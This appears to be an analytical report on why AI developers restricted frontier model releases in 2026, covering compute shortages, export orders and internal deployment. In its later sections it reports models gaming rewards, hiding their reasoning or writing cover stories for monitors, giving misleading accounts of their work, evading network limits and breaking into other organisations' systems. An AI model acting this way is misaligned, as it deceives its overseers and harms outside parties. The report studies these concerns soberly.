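Anthropic was short of chips that spring. On 4 April, three days before the announcement, it stopped people from using Claude subscriptions with outside agent programs, which can use a lot of computing power. R&D World noted that Anthropic's chat site had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, which means about 27 hours of failures. OpenAI had shut down its video generator, Sora, in March because it needed the chips for programming and business customers. Mythos was larger than Anthropic's earlier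 models, so each reply took more computing power, and 50 partners were much easier to serve than the public.

Anthropic's terms for Fable 5 are further evidence of a shortage. Subscribers could use the model at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would have to pay for each use. Anthropic said it would put Fable back into its subscriptions when "sufficient capacity" allowed.

A chip shortage can't explain why Anthropic split its model into two versions in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model and cost the same, so a Mythos user presumably needs about as many chips as a Fable user. Yet Anthropic sold Fable to anyone and restricted Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. This difference in access is the best evidence that Anthropic was really worried about misuse.

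The evidence from April is less clear. Anthropic's partners included companies whose software much of the world depends on, but they were also some of the richest customers it could have chosen. By June, Anthropic had better safeguards and a cheaper model. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) put the price at less than half that of Mythos Preview. Either change could have made a public release possible. The shortage probably made Anthropic more willing to wait, and may have delayed the release by some weeks.

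Keeping a model private also makes it harder to copy by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sharing information about how to stop Chinese companies from doing this, and a restricted release leaves fewer accounts to watch. Anthropic was protecting its lead as well as the world's software. Fable 5 came with a classifier that looks for distillation and a measure that secretly makes the model less useful to anyone who seems to be building a rival frontier model.

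Big Technology asked whether calling a model "most dangerous" had become a way of advertising it as "most powerful". Tech Trenches went further and matched Anthropic's warnings with its product launches and its steps towards a stock-market listing. The dates do match, but Anthropic launched something in nearly every month from September to November, so almost any warning would have come close to a launch. Tech Trenches also admits that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic certainly benefited from the publicity of announcing Mythos, but publicity doesn't explain why it then refused to sell the model to most of the people who had heard about it.

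The publicity explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra even less well. The Wall Street Journal, not OpenAI, first reported the decision, and OpenAI had to admit that its newest model was in some ways worse than its predecessor. OpenAI also had another reason for caution that week, since it had just disclosed that its models had accessed two US government websites without permission. That scrutiny may have made a doubtful release seem riskier.

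### Governments as gatekeepers

In China, a developer needs the state's permission to offer a chatbot to the public. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 required services capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Baidu let invited users try Ernie Bot in March and opened it to everyone at the end of August, after receiving approval. The rules do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they affect release more than development.

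The United States had no such system when Anthropic released Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, citing national security. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to a Reuters report published by TechCentral. The company may have had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and officials were moving towards allowing Fable as well.

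The June order was legally binding. The government issued it as an export control, a type of rule that normally restricts the sale of weapons and sensitive technology abroad, and companies can be penalized for breaking such rules. Anthropic had already decided that Fable was safe enough for the public, so the suspension doesn't count as voluntary restraint.

On 26 June, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. OpenAI offered the model to a small group of vetted partners, gave the government their details, and released it to the public in July. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers."

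Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process. Developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, so the government can check for dangers, such as whether the model could help with cyberattacks. The public gets the model only after the partners do. Google used this process for Argon.

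A company can legally refuse a request, but OpenAI got its request within two weeks of the government forcing a competitor's best models offline. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a dispute with the government could have worried investors. OpenAI probably felt it had little choice. Whether a developer was asked or forced still matters when judging it, because a request leaves room to negotiate, and OpenAI insisted that this level of government control should not become permanent.

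The Chinese system is also more predictable than the American one. Baidu knew that it needed approval before opening Ernie Bot to everyone. Anthropic had launched Fable before the order came, so it had to withdraw the model from customers already using it. A developer that fears such an order has a reason to keep a strong model private from the start, or at least to show it to officials first.

### What a developer gains from a private model

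A developer can profit from a model without selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from Apollo Research, predicted that companies would increasingly use their most advanced systems only internally. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception.

They argue that researchers' time is the scarcest resource in an AI company. If a model can do part of the researchers' work, the company builds its next model faster. That model does even more of the work, and as this repeats, the company furthest ahead can increase its lead. Selling the model would let rivals use it to speed up their own research, so a company might choose to release less, even if releasing more would earn money.

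People outside the company would know little about such a model. Stix and colleagues worried that a company might let a deceptive model help design its successors without noticing the deception, and that one company could gain a dangerous amount of power before any government found out. They examined more than 20 existing and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most cases the word "deploy" could, but need not, be read to include use inside a company. They acknowledged that there was little public evidence about what companies were doing.

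In 2026, thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when Google announced it. Google later reported that teams using the model had submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents and had to undo almost a third fewer changes. Google published these figures to sell the model, and they reflect a fairly short period of private use.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. According to Tech Trenches, it found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the finding alongside Amodei's appeals for a slower pace. METR attributed around 80% of the extra speed to Anthropic's own use of AI.

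This supports the first step of Stix and colleagues' argument, that AI can speed up AI research. It does not show how much of the help came from private models, since Anthropic's staff could presumably also use the versions it sells. METR found that AI mostly assisted researchers rather than replacing them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so even this rare outside check gave the public only partial information.

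Anthropic has begun to limit its own use of new frontier models. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei said that for the first 14 days, the company would not use a new frontier model for research on more capable models, though safety research could start at once. According to Rojas, he also said that Anthropic had limited full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company appears to check whether it keeps to the 14 days.

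A company that kept every strong model private would still pay for training, but it would lose the revenue from its best product and would not learn from users. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter in 2026, and Anthropic depended on customers who could leave for a better model. These pressures probably explain why most of the restricted models of 2026, or close relatives of them, reached the public within weeks. The incentive that Stix and colleagues describe would become stronger if a private model ever sped up research enough to be worth more than the lost sales.

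### The warnings from employees

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said both companies had private models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to control in tests.

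Her sources described two technical problems. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at earning them by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. One of the main ways developers notice this cheating is by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The sources said the most advanced private models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people checking it.

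Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, or to keep the strongest ones for internal use and sell access only for certain kinds of work. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

Mills named none of these people, and her article gives no test results that an outsider could check. She had two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but few compared with the staff of two large companies, and some worked at neither company. Her September report on OpenAI's revenue, which also relied on unnamed sources, appears to have been wrong. The strongest claim, that the companies cannot control their private models, therefore needs better evidence.

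The general picture is more credible because it matches the companies' public statements. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it gave misleading accounts of its work. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed on 18 November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got around the limits on its network access.

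Both companies replied to Axios, and neither denied having such models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the article contained no response from executives to the claim that they would favour profit.

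The spokesperson's first point is well supported. Unreleased OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic has disclosed that four of its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. None of these incidents required a public release. Restricting access to a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but does much less if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour during training and testing.

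### Four ways to be first

Different companies can now be first to build a model of a given strength, to use it internally, to offer it to selected customers and to offer it to the public, though sometimes one company is first at all four.

On 8 April 2026, Anthropic had the strongest model that anyone had announced, and about 50 organisations could use it. Among the models open to the public, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Outsiders could not tell which company had the best model for internal use. Anthropic was the obvious candidate, but OpenAI had published no scores for Spud, its own large unreleased model.

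Four developers could each truthfully claim to have been first, each in a different sense. One might finish a model and spend months testing it, while a second lets its researchers use a similar model straight away. A third might be the first to sell access to banks and security firms, and a fourth might be the first to release a model to everyone, even if it finished that model slightly later. The US government might see some of these models before any customer does.

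This makes it harder to measure who leads. In 2023, people could compare the best chatbots by trying them, and the order of public releases gave a rough idea of which companies were ahead. By late 2026, the public models showed only what each developer had been able and willing to sell. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that in September, after Altman and Amodei had backed a slower pace, Musk said research was unlikely to slow down but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If that happened, the gap between the best private and public models would grow, and the public would have to take the developers' word for how large it was.
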